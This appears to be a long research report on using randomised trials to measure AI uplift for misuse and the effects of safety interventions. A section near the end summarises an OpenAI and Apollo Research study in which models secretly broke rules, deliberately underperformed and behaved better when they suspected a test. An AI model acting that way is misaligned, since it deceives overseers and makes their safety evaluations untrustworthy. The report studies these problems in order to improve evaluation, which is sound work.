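Providers can change a model without telling its users. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse many more requests although its name had not changed, and that the research team could no longer get the earlier version. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points to people's success rate before such an update and 4 points after it. If half the participants do the task before the update and half after, the trial's estimate will be an average gain of about 12 points, which is not the effect of either version.

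A model change does less damage to a trial when the researchers know about it. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 to their trial on 7 August 2025, with 12 of the 39 sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. All participants had started together, and everyone in the AI arm got each new model on the same day, so the comparison with the control arm stayed fair. But the trial now measured the effect of having three companies' latest models over those eight weeks, rather than the effect of a fixed set of models. This is arguably closer to what a real novice would have. The trial cannot show whether GPT-5 helped more than the older models, because participants already had weeks of practice when they got it.

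Paskov and colleagues are more concerned about trials in which participants have different versions of a model at the same time. Random assignment still makes the two arms comparable, but the result is an average over versions that the researchers may be unable to identify. Comparisons within the AI arm are less reliable. For example, if a provider gives its newest model to heavy users first, heavy use will look more helpful than it is.

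Practitioners want providers to guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study, with an identifier for the model and its settings. Researchers need the provider's cooperation for this, unless they run a downloadable model on their own computers, where nobody else can update it. Freezing the model makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be out of date by the end of the study. Freezing is better for testing a claim about one particular model, while letting models change and recording when they do is better for finding out what novices can do with the AI available to them.

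### AI use in the control arm

If a fraction c of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI arm does, the difference between the arms shrinks to (1 − c) times the true effect. The trial then needs roughly 1 ÷ (1 − c)² times as many participants to detect it.

| Share of the control arm using AI | Measured gain if the true gain is 10 points | Participants needed, compared with no contamination |
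|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 points | 1.1 times as many |
| 20% | 8 points | 1.6 times as many |
| 40% | 6 points | 2.8 times as many |

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the four people who admitted using AI made up 5% of the control arm, and they had used it in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Contamination therefore probably made little difference, even if a few others used AI without admitting it. The researchers could block AI tools because they controlled the network and supplied the laptops and phones. They also banned participants from studying the tasks at home, which is harder to enforce.

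Some practitioners recommend an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing any pay. This is an easy way to estimate contamination, but the main analysis should still include the people who confess, for the same reason that it includes people who drop out. Researchers can then check whether excluding those who confessed changes the result. Bonuses for success make contamination more likely because they give participants in the control arm a reason to cheat.

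Blocking AI is much harder outside a laboratory, because the tools people use for their ordinary work increasingly include it. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), an article from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, compares the problem to randomising internet access in a country where people are rapidly getting online anyway. The trial would measure the effect of the access researchers provided compared with whatever access people had found for themselves. Researchers can forbid participants to use AI, but then some people may refuse to take part.

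### METR's trials of software developers

METR's experience with programmers shows how quickly this can happen. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could use search engines for every task, even though some search engines use AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

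Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models.

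METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time per task with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
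| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving is larger than chance would easily explain. (A rough calculation, treating the two estimates as independent with 95% intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.02.) Better AI tools are one possible cause, but the ten developers who returned may not have been typical of the original 16, and the developers in the second trial chose their tasks differently.

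More developers refused to take part than before because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR thinks its lower pay also put people off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. Across all ten, it saves 18.5%. If the developer keeps the three tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of 5%, which is correct only for the other seven.

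Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had submitted once they learned that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. METR considered this less serious than people holding back tasks, but it can bias the comparison between tasks done with and without AI because it happens after random assignment. For example, suppose half the tasks are easy and take one hour with or without AI, while the other half are hard and take five hours without it and four with it. AI then cuts the average from 3 hours to 2.5. But if developers abandon half of the hard tasks assigned without AI, the average for the remaining tasks without AI is only 2.3 hours, and AI appears to slow people down. Researchers can correct some of this bias by adjusting for how long developers had expected each task to take, as Becker and colleagues did in the first trial.

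Measuring time had become harder too. Developers who used AI agents (programs that carry out a task with little supervision) often worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long the original task had taken.

METR concluded that AI probably saved developers more time than the second trial suggests, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. That seems right, since the people who expected AI to help most were the most likely to stay out of the trial or hold back tasks.

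Laboratory trials with novices avoid part of this problem because the researchers set the tasks, but they can still miss people who depend on AI. Hong and colleagues could not include anyone who refused random assignment. As more people come to rely on AI, those willing to risk eight weeks without it may become less like the people who would use it to attempt an attack.

### METR's new design

METR considered continuing with shorter experiments and higher pay, or randomly assigning each developer to do every task with AI or every task without it. Under the second design, developers would have no incentive to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. METR also planned to keep testing AI agents on their own, and to use surveys and records of real work.

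Surveys and work records are quicker than trials, but they have no control arm. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. Asking about value accounts for changes in the work people take on because of AI, which a question about speed would miss. The answers still rely on people's own judgement, and the developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their speed.

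Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the work of 41 contributors to Codex, a programming tool. The share of their working days on which they produced at least 12 hours' worth of work was 15% in the first few weeks of data, from spring 2025, then 7% in the third quarter of 2025 and 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI considers the later increase suggestive of uplift but not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

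Another of METR's options was to give everyone the same task. METR's note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of this design with models from that year. Participants had eight hours to reduce the running time of a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

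Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. Giving the control arm an older model is sensible when people refuse to give up AI, but it measures only what the newer model adds. To estimate the total effect of AI, researchers would have to multiply the results of several such comparisons, starting with a trial in which some people had no AI. The errors would accumulate. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, the product of four could be wrong by a factor of about 1.7.

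The speed-up also depends on how quickly the task gets harder. If people with Opus 4.6 made nearly all their progress in the first five hours, even a slightly better model would appear to save several hours. METR says the note has had less review than its main research, so the figure of 1.8 is best treated as a test of the method.

### Results that come too late

The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In his essay for METR, Luca Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but Righetti points out that benchmarks often become too easy within months. He thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a large study, limits trials more than cost does.

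At the same cost per person, the 640-person trial needed to test whether AI doubles novices' completion rate would cost about $8 million. The actual cost could be lower, since Righetti says most costs are fixed.

The time trials take is a bigger problem than their cost. AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the 2025 laboratory trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after it ended. Trials in economics are no quicker. The Center for Global Development found that 741 registered studies of AI, mostly on subjects such as education and work, were planned to last 11.3 months on average. That spans more than three generations of leading AI companies' flagship models.

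Even a model that doesn't change can become more useful after a trial, as people learn how to use it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse what people can do with AI now with what they could do a few years after a model's release. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both, but a trial measures only what people can do now. Researchers could partly capture later ability by giving some participants months of practice with AI beforehand, though this would make the trial even slower.

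Evidence of large uplift stays relevant longer than evidence of little or no uplift. If novices had gained a great deal from the models of mid-2025, there would be little reason to expect them to gain less from better models, unless developers had added stronger safeguards. But a finding of little or no uplift can become outdated as soon as a much better model appears, so delay is a particular problem for developers who want to use a trial to show that their latest model is safe.

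Researchers can shorten some of the delay. The Center for Global Development proposes a public registry where they would post results before writing a paper and record failed pilots. Access to entries on weapons risks would have to be restricted. The center also suggests networks of research sites, like those that run clinical trials, so that each team doesn't have to start from nothing. One practitioner suggested using AI agents as participants in pilots. Agents might expose confusing instructions cheaply, but they would be a poor guide to how many people will succeed, since the simulated patients in the medical advice trial failed to predict real people's mistakes.

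Researchers can also reuse data from old trials. Rodriguez and colleagues used the 2025 laboratory transcripts to compare the advice participants received with the advice 2026 models give. This updates the evidence on the quality of advice without recruiting new participants. It cannot show how participants would have performed with the newer models, because a better answer might have led them to ask different questions and run the experiment differently.

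Trials could also be designed to give results that apply to more than one model. The Center for Global Development recommends adding a third arm with a cheaper model, to test what governments could afford to provide at scale. In a misuse trial, an arm with a weaker model would show whether uplift rises with capability, and so whether a stronger model is likely to add more. Such predictions work only while progress is fairly steady. As the Center notes, a trial of text-only models would be little help in predicting the effects of models that can speak.

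### Regular and continuous trials

Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, in addition to the benchmarks that developers run on every new model. Each trial would test several models and show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people can do. This is more practical than a trial for every release, but the delays could still be long. If a model were released just after one trial started, the next might not begin for six months and would take another two months to run. If publication took as long as it did in 2025, the results would appear 14 months after the model's release. Faster reporting would help more than more frequent trials, because six of those months would come after the experiment ended.

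Righetti suggests that researchers could keep a single trial running if governments needed continuous evidence. Testing several models at once would save money because the models could share a control arm. With 320 people per arm, a trial of three models and one control arm would require 1,280 people, compared with 1,920 for three separate trials.

Righetti says that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can use all the models, as in the 2025 trial. But to measure each model's effect separately, researchers would need a new group of participants for each one.

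Researchers would also have to keep recruiting people to the control arm. Suppose 10% of people complete a task without AI in spring. By autumn, better online tutorials have raised this to 20%, while 30% succeed with a new model. The model adds 10 percentage points compared with the autumn control arm. If researchers reused the spring control arm to save money, they would report a gain of 20 points.

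A company that releases a model in stages could turn the release into a trial by choosing at random who gets the model first. But there is no control group once everyone has access, so the company would learn only about short-term effects on common outcomes. Trials in schools can also measure common outcomes quickly. In Sierra Leone, researchers tested an AI tutor on more than 1,700 students and found a gain in mathematics of 0.26 standard deviations after eight weeks.

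For dangerous capabilities, Righetti's schedule depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds substantial uplift after a company has released a model through its own service, the company can still tighten the safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, so a trial of a downloadable model would have to come before release.

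## Can trials measure how much safety interventions reduce harm?

A developer that discovers substantial uplift after releasing a model can tighten its safeguards. To find out how much harm the tighter safeguards prevent, it has to compare the same model with and without them.

The effect of a safety intervention is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it, once people have adapted. A negative number means the intervention prevents harm. Suppose 50 people a month complete a harmful task, and a new filter cuts this to 10. Three months later, 25 of the 40 people it initially stopped each month have found another way to complete the task. The first month's data give an effect of −40, but the lasting effect is −15.

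To estimate such effects, researchers can randomly assign people in an uplift trial, users of a product, or runs of a model.

### An extra arm in an uplift trial

Researchers can test safeguards against misuse by adding a third arm to an uplift trial. Participants in all three arms have the internet. One arm has nothing else, one also has a model without safeguards, and one has the same model with safeguards. The difference in performance between the two AI arms is the effect of the safeguards. The difference between the internet-only arm and the arm using the model without safeguards is the uplift that the safeguards could remove.

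This design needs more people than a simple uplift trial. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 20% with the unprotected model and 12% with the protected one, a trial needs about 200 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the uplift. Detecting the effect of the safeguards takes about 325 per arm, because the difference is 8 percentage points instead of 10.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a three-arm trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts. The trial included the ordinary version of Claude 3, trained to be both helpful and harmless, and a version trained only to be helpful. Anthropic found no significant uplift. With about ten people per arm, the trial had little chance of detecting a difference between the two versions. And if the helpful-only version really gave no uplift, there was none for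 the harmlessness training to prevent. The framework's own three-arm trial had 527 red teams, so much larger studies of this type are possible.

Without a trial arm that uses AI without safeguards, researchers have to infer the safeguards' effect from what participants tell them. Zhang and colleagues, whose novices gained so much from AI on written biology tasks, report that 89.6% of participants with AI said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information, which is useful for both research and weapons. They conclude that current safety techniques do little to reduce misuse. Scale AI, whose researchers helped run the study, describes the result as nearly 90% of participants "indicating no meaningful barriers".

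The evidence is weaker than either description suggests. The researchers' written questions to participants did not mention safeguards. Participants wrote free-form notes after each task, and a language model coded the notes for themes, including trouble with safety filters. It found that theme for 10.4% of participants, and the 89.6% figure covers everyone else. A participant who met several refusals but didn't write about them would therefore count as having had little difficulty.

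The coding may be unreliable. It recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the control arm, who were not allowed to use a model, so either the coding was wrong or the label meant something else. The percentages for the AI arm also fit a total of 77, although the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

Even an accurate figure would not measure the safeguards' effect, because the study had no arm in which people used the same models without safeguards. Participants may have met few refusals because the safeguards were weak, or because benchmark questions seldom look dangerous. But when the researchers gave four models the long virology design task without a human user, two refused most or all of it. Few participants complained about refusals, possibly because they could switch to another model.

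Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals. Researchers could test this in a trial by giving one arm refusals and another misleading answers. They would also need to measure how often the wrong answers misled legitimate users.

### Users of a product

When a safeguard protects ordinary users from harm, researchers can recruit the people it is for and don't need stand-ins.

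*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. However, by a rough calculation, a comparison of two interfaces with about 327 users each has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is 0.2 standard deviations or larger, so the study may have missed smaller effects.

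People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. The result therefore doesn't show whether limiting daily use would help. To find out, a company would have to impose a limit on a random half of its users and compare everyone in the two halves, including people who never reach the limit.

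In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship with the user, a feature that developers can control directly. They adjusted the internal calculations of a downloadable model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

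Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made users sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and increased their intention to seek AI companionship by about as much. Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health. The 95% interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects over a month.

These results also estimate what would happen if a developer made a warm chatbot colder. Making an extremely warm chatbot slightly colder might increase attachment, because attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot and weaker with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the strongest attachment. They also tested another plausible safeguard, preventing the chatbot from remembering earlier conversations, and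 found that it made little difference to most outcomes.

The trial illustrates why researchers should wait for users to adapt. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. In a companion trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and warmth had no significant effect on their intention to seek AI companionship a month later. An experiment with one conversation would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warm chatbots and failed to detect the demand that built up over four weeks.

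Attachment to a chatbot is still a surrogate for harm. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. But average health did not change, so it is unclear how much harm a developer would prevent by reducing attachment.

Shorter experiments can isolate the effect of a single design choice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes one in which 1,161 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive an ordinary reply or one of five manipulative ones, such as a plea not to leave. But people's reactions to one farewell cannot show whether removing such replies would make anyone better off after months of use.

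The choice of control arm also matters. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either chatted with the companion chatbot Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. This comparison can show whether using the product is harmful, but not which change would make it safer.

Users may also influence each other, for example if classmates discuss what a chatbot told them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to account for this. This can mean assigning whole classes or workplaces instead of individuals, which reduces statistical power. If each group has m people and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same group, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many participants to keep the same power.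 For classes of 30 and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 2.5 times as many.

### Runs of a model

Developers also try to make the model itself behave better. Researchers can test whether this has worked by comparing runs of the model, meaning separate conversations or attempts at a task. Runs cost little, and researchers can copy a conversation at any point and continue it both with and without the treatment.

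*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated users. When a chatbot gave its first worrying reply, the researchers continued the conversation once from that reply and once from a safer rewrite. The chatbot's next reply was less worrying after the rewrite than after the original, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that correcting one reply improves the next, but it provides no direct evidence about users' health, because no real users took part.

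Comparing runs can also separate a safeguard's effect from the model's own caution. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports a test of AI biology assistants with 1,188 draft answers. Two complete systems met the criteria the researchers had registered, but a later analysis found that neither safeguard applied to the drafts made the systems more selective. The selectivity apparently came from the model that wrote the drafts. If the researchers had tested only the complete systems, they could have attributed the selectivity to the safeguards.

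Comparisons between runs of a model are harder to interpret when the model can recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

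However, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get excellent results and still be dangerous in real use.

Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. Before training, it recognises 30% of tests, so its rate of covert action in tests is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2%, or 14.6%. If training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, that rate falls to 3.8%. In real use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, the rate is still 20%.

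More runs would not solve this problem, because the training itself makes the model more likely to recognise tests. Counting only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test would not be enough either, because those runs may involve different scenarios, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

The researchers therefore edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove the idea that the situation was a test, then let the models continue. The models acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. This is causal evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, and the researchers concluded that such recognition might explain part of the fall in covert actions. The edits can't establish how large that part is in ordinary use, since a model may respond differently to edited reasoning than to its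 own.

A large number of runs can also make the sample look larger than it is. If a developer trains one model with a new method and one without it, 10,000 runs of each will give a precise estimate of the difference between those two models. That estimate is enough for deciding whether to release a particular model, but the experiment still has only one model per training method. To show that the method itself works, the developer would have to train several models each way, which would be very expensive for the largest ones. The similar falls for o3 and o4-mini are a modest form of replication.

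### Determined attackers and rare harms

Real attackers, unlike the participants in a well-run trial, can share what they learn. If one participant in 100 finds a gap in a safeguard, the trial will show that the safeguard stopped the other 99. If a real attacker found the same gap and told others about it, the safeguard could fail for all of them until the developer closed the gap.

Volunteers also have less time and less reason to look for gaps than a determined attacker. Skilled red-teamers are therefore a better guide to the worst case, but their success rate cannot show what share of ordinary attempts a safeguard would stop. Analysts can combine both kinds of evidence in a model of the overall risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) outlines such a model as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It describes this as a toy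 model with highly uncertain parameters, and cautions that very conservative assumptions could cause false alarms and unnecessary burdens on companies.

Rare harms are hard to measure in product trials too. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm each month and a design change halved that number, a month-long trial would need about 470,000 users per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Academic researchers could not recruit that many, but a large chatbot company could run the trial on its own users. The company would still need a way to learn about harm that happens after people close the app.

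### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

A trial that withholds a safeguard might harm participants, whereas volunteers in an uplift trial lose little by going without a chatbot. Medical ethics generally allows random assignment only when there is genuine uncertainty about which option is better. If a company already has good evidence that a warning prevents suicides, it should not withhold the warning from half its users just to measure the effect more precisely.

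In trials of misuse, the danger is mainly to other people, because a participant given an unprotected model could learn something dangerous and use it later. Researchers can reduce this risk with stand-in tasks, like the harmless virus in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Such a trial measures a safeguard's effect only if the safeguard treats the stand-in task as it would a dangerous one. A filter that correctly allows harmless requests will appear ineffective.

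Companies can often run a trial without removing protection by comparing the current safeguard with a stronger one. This doesn't measure the total effect of having a safeguard, but companies can use the result to decide whether to replace the current one. Researchers can also agree in advance to stop a trial early if one arm does much worse. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants throughout their trial.

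Trials also commonly exclude vulnerable people as another precaution, but this can remove the people a safeguard would help most. Kirk and colleagues point out that their results describe the general population, whereas reports of mental health crises suggest that vulnerable users can suffer direct harm. A safeguard could be essential for those users and still have no measurable effect on average. Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to simulated users in crisis without putting anyone at risk, but they then have to assume that real users would react the same way.

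### Attackers who use another model

A safeguard on one company's model prevents less harm if attackers can switch to another model. Suppose the safeguard stops 90 of 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed. If 60% of the people it stops succeed just as well with another model, 54 of those attempts still succeed. The safeguard also missed ten, so 64 attempts succeed in total and harm falls by 36%.

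If a safeguard stops a share b of attempts, and a share s of those stopped attempts then succeed with another model, the net reduction is b × (1 − s).

| Stopped attempts that succeed with another model | Net reduction if the safeguard stops 90% | Net reduction if it stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 30% | 63% | 69% |
| 60% | 36% | 40% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |

If a safeguard stops 90% of attempts and 60% of the stopped attempts succeed elsewhere, raising the share stopped to 99% adds less than 4 percentage points to the net reduction. Halving the share that succeed elsewhere instead adds 27 points.

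A trial in which participants can use only the company's model would find a 90% reduction. To measure the net effect, researchers could let participants in every AI arm also use any other publicly available model. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants several models for a similar reason, but did not vary the safeguards. The estimate would apply only to the models available at the time. If a more capable model without safeguards appeared a month later, the net effect would shrink even though the safeguard had not changed.

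The effect of one company's safeguard also depends on what other companies do. Suppose only two companies offer models, and the models are equally capable. If one company adds a safeguard, attackers can switch to the other company's model, so the net effect is close to zero. A trial of either safeguard alone would therefore show almost no benefit, although adding both could prevent most of the harm because attackers would have no unprotected model to switch to. Governments considering a rule for all developers therefore need to test the safeguards together, for example by giving one arm of a trial protected versions of every model.

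Substitution can bias product trials in a similar way. People who dislike a colder chatbot may move to a warmer rival. A company that examined only its own records would then see attachment fall, even if those people had become just as attached to the rival. Researchers should therefore survey everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

### Staggered releases and before-and-after comparisons

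Companies can test a safeguard without permanently withholding it from anyone by introducing it in stages. For example, a company could divide its markets into six groups and turn on the safeguard in one group each month, in random order. Until the last group has it, the company can compare markets with and without the safeguard in the same month. This removes the influence of anything that changes everywhere at once, such as the release of a new model.

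A staggered release has fewer independent units than a trial that assigns individuals. Six groups of markets may differ widely by chance, however many users they contain. If attackers take a year to adapt, a six-month release will also miss much of the eventual loss of protection. The company could extend the schedule, but that would bring back the ethical problem of making people wait.

A before-and-after comparison needs no control group, but it provides no direct evidence of what would have happened without the safeguard. Suppose monthly reports of some harm number 100, 95, 90 and 85 before a company adds a safeguard, and 80, 75, 70 and 65 afterwards. The monthly average falls from 92.5 to 72.5, but the existing trend accounts for the entire fall. With data from many earlier months, an analyst can project the trend forward and look for a departure from it, but she still has to assume that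 the trend would have continued without the safeguard.

Comparing misuse before and after a safeguard is added can be misleading. Companies may add safeguards after an unusually bad month, when the next month would probably have been better anyway, which can make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Better detection can make it look less effective. If a new filter also records the harmful requests it blocks, reported misuse may rise while actual harm falls.

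*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) used a before-and-after design to test a browser tool that flags problems in chatbot replies, such as flattery or possibly invented facts. In the first week, the tool recorded problems in the conversations of 45 frequent chatbot users without showing them warnings. In the second week, it displayed the warnings. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of potential harms, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in their behaviour. *Safety Nudges* acknowledges that changes between the two weeks cannot be attributed to the tool alone.

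The results may also be more favourable than they would be among ordinary users. Only 45 of the 134 eligible people set up the tool and completed both weeks. The researchers paid a bonus of up to $40 for rating warnings, so participants had a reason to read them that most people would not have.

A randomised version would have been easy to set up, because the tool could already hide its warnings. Elangovan and colleagues could have kept them hidden from a random half of the users in the second week, but a trial with 45 users would have detected only a large effect. Randomly hiding individual warnings would have provided far more data, because the tool flagged 1,537 replies that week. But a user who has just read a warning about flattery may be more sceptical of the next reply, even if it has no warning. The difference between replies with and without warnings would then understate the tool's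 effect.

### When to randomise

Randomisation is the best method for most changes to a chatbot's design, such as its warmth, warnings or usage limits. The people at risk are the users, a company can easily assign them at random, and researchers can directly measure common outcomes such as loneliness. A staggered release in random order is better when good evidence already suggests that the change will help but it is uncertain by how much.

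Randomisation is also the best way to measure how much refusals and filters hinder unskilled people who work alone. One arm of the trial should use the model without these safeguards, and participants should be free to use other models. For skilled attackers who share information, red-teaming is more useful, because developers mainly need to know whether anyone can find a gap and how quickly they can close it.

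For training that changes a model's behaviour, developers first have to compare many runs. They also have to manipulate the model's awareness of being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did, and monitor its behaviour in real use.

Some measures can't be tested in a randomised trial because nobody can be assigned to a control arm. A law that applies to every developer takes effect across a whole country at once, and a decision to withhold a model's weights (the files people need to run it themselves) affects everyone in the world. Governments can study such laws only by comparing periods or countries. Even those comparisons may be impossible for a decision about weights, and developers have to rely on estimates of uplift and of what attackers could use instead.

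## How much evidence is needed before acting

Developers and governments usually have to decide on safeguards while the evidence about uplift is still inconclusive. Their decision in the meantime depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer can release a model without extra safeguards if critics must first show that the model is dangerous, but has to protect or withhold it if the developer must first show that it is safe.

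Making trials the reference method wouldn't settle how much evidence is needed before acting. One supporter of trials could demand a significant gain before requiring a safeguard, while another could demand a trial that rules out a large gain before allowing a release. RAND's exercise with 12 teams would have led to opposite decisions under these two rules, because it established neither that language models helped the planners nor that they didn't. When trials are too small to show a significant gain or rule out a large one, the decision depends more on the choice of rule than on the data.

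### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to fulfil them, though companies may show compliance by other means. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

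The code places the burden of proof on the developer. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. It must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or recall the model, then repeat the assessment. Independent evaluators must usually test the model too, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote.

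The code does not rank trials above other evaluation methods. It lists human uplift studies, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations as examples, and calls for developers to choose methods that suit the risk. Full evaluations by any method must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The suggested ways to show internal validity include large enough samples, statistical power and blinding, so a developer would have to defend a trial with ten people per arm as carefully as a benchmark.

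Some of the code's details favour quicker methods. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and that minimum is half the length of the eight-week laboratory trial. A developer can also skip independent evaluation if a new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks than a model already accepted as safe, and there is no other reason to expect more risk. This exemption saves effort, but it could miss a model that novices find easier to use even though its scores have not changed.

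### Company thresholds

The code leaves companies to define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. They must also allow a safety margin for poor elicitation, later gains in capability and attackers bypassing safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already set thresholds for biological weapons. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

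Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, so if a trial estimates that AI doubles novices' success rate, someone still has to decide whether that is "significant" or "meaningful".

The two policies also place the burden of proof differently. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model without stronger safeguards only if it showed that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Read literally, that rule applies only once OpenAI has concluded that a model has reached that threshold.

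Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), beside the code's rules on whether to release a model. An earlier comparison by Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial by Google DeepMind, so any public judgement the company had made about uplift by then probably relied on other evidence.

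Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on such thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*. This brings the policy closer to the mixed-evidence position but also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic has kept a commitment.

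### How companies have read their results

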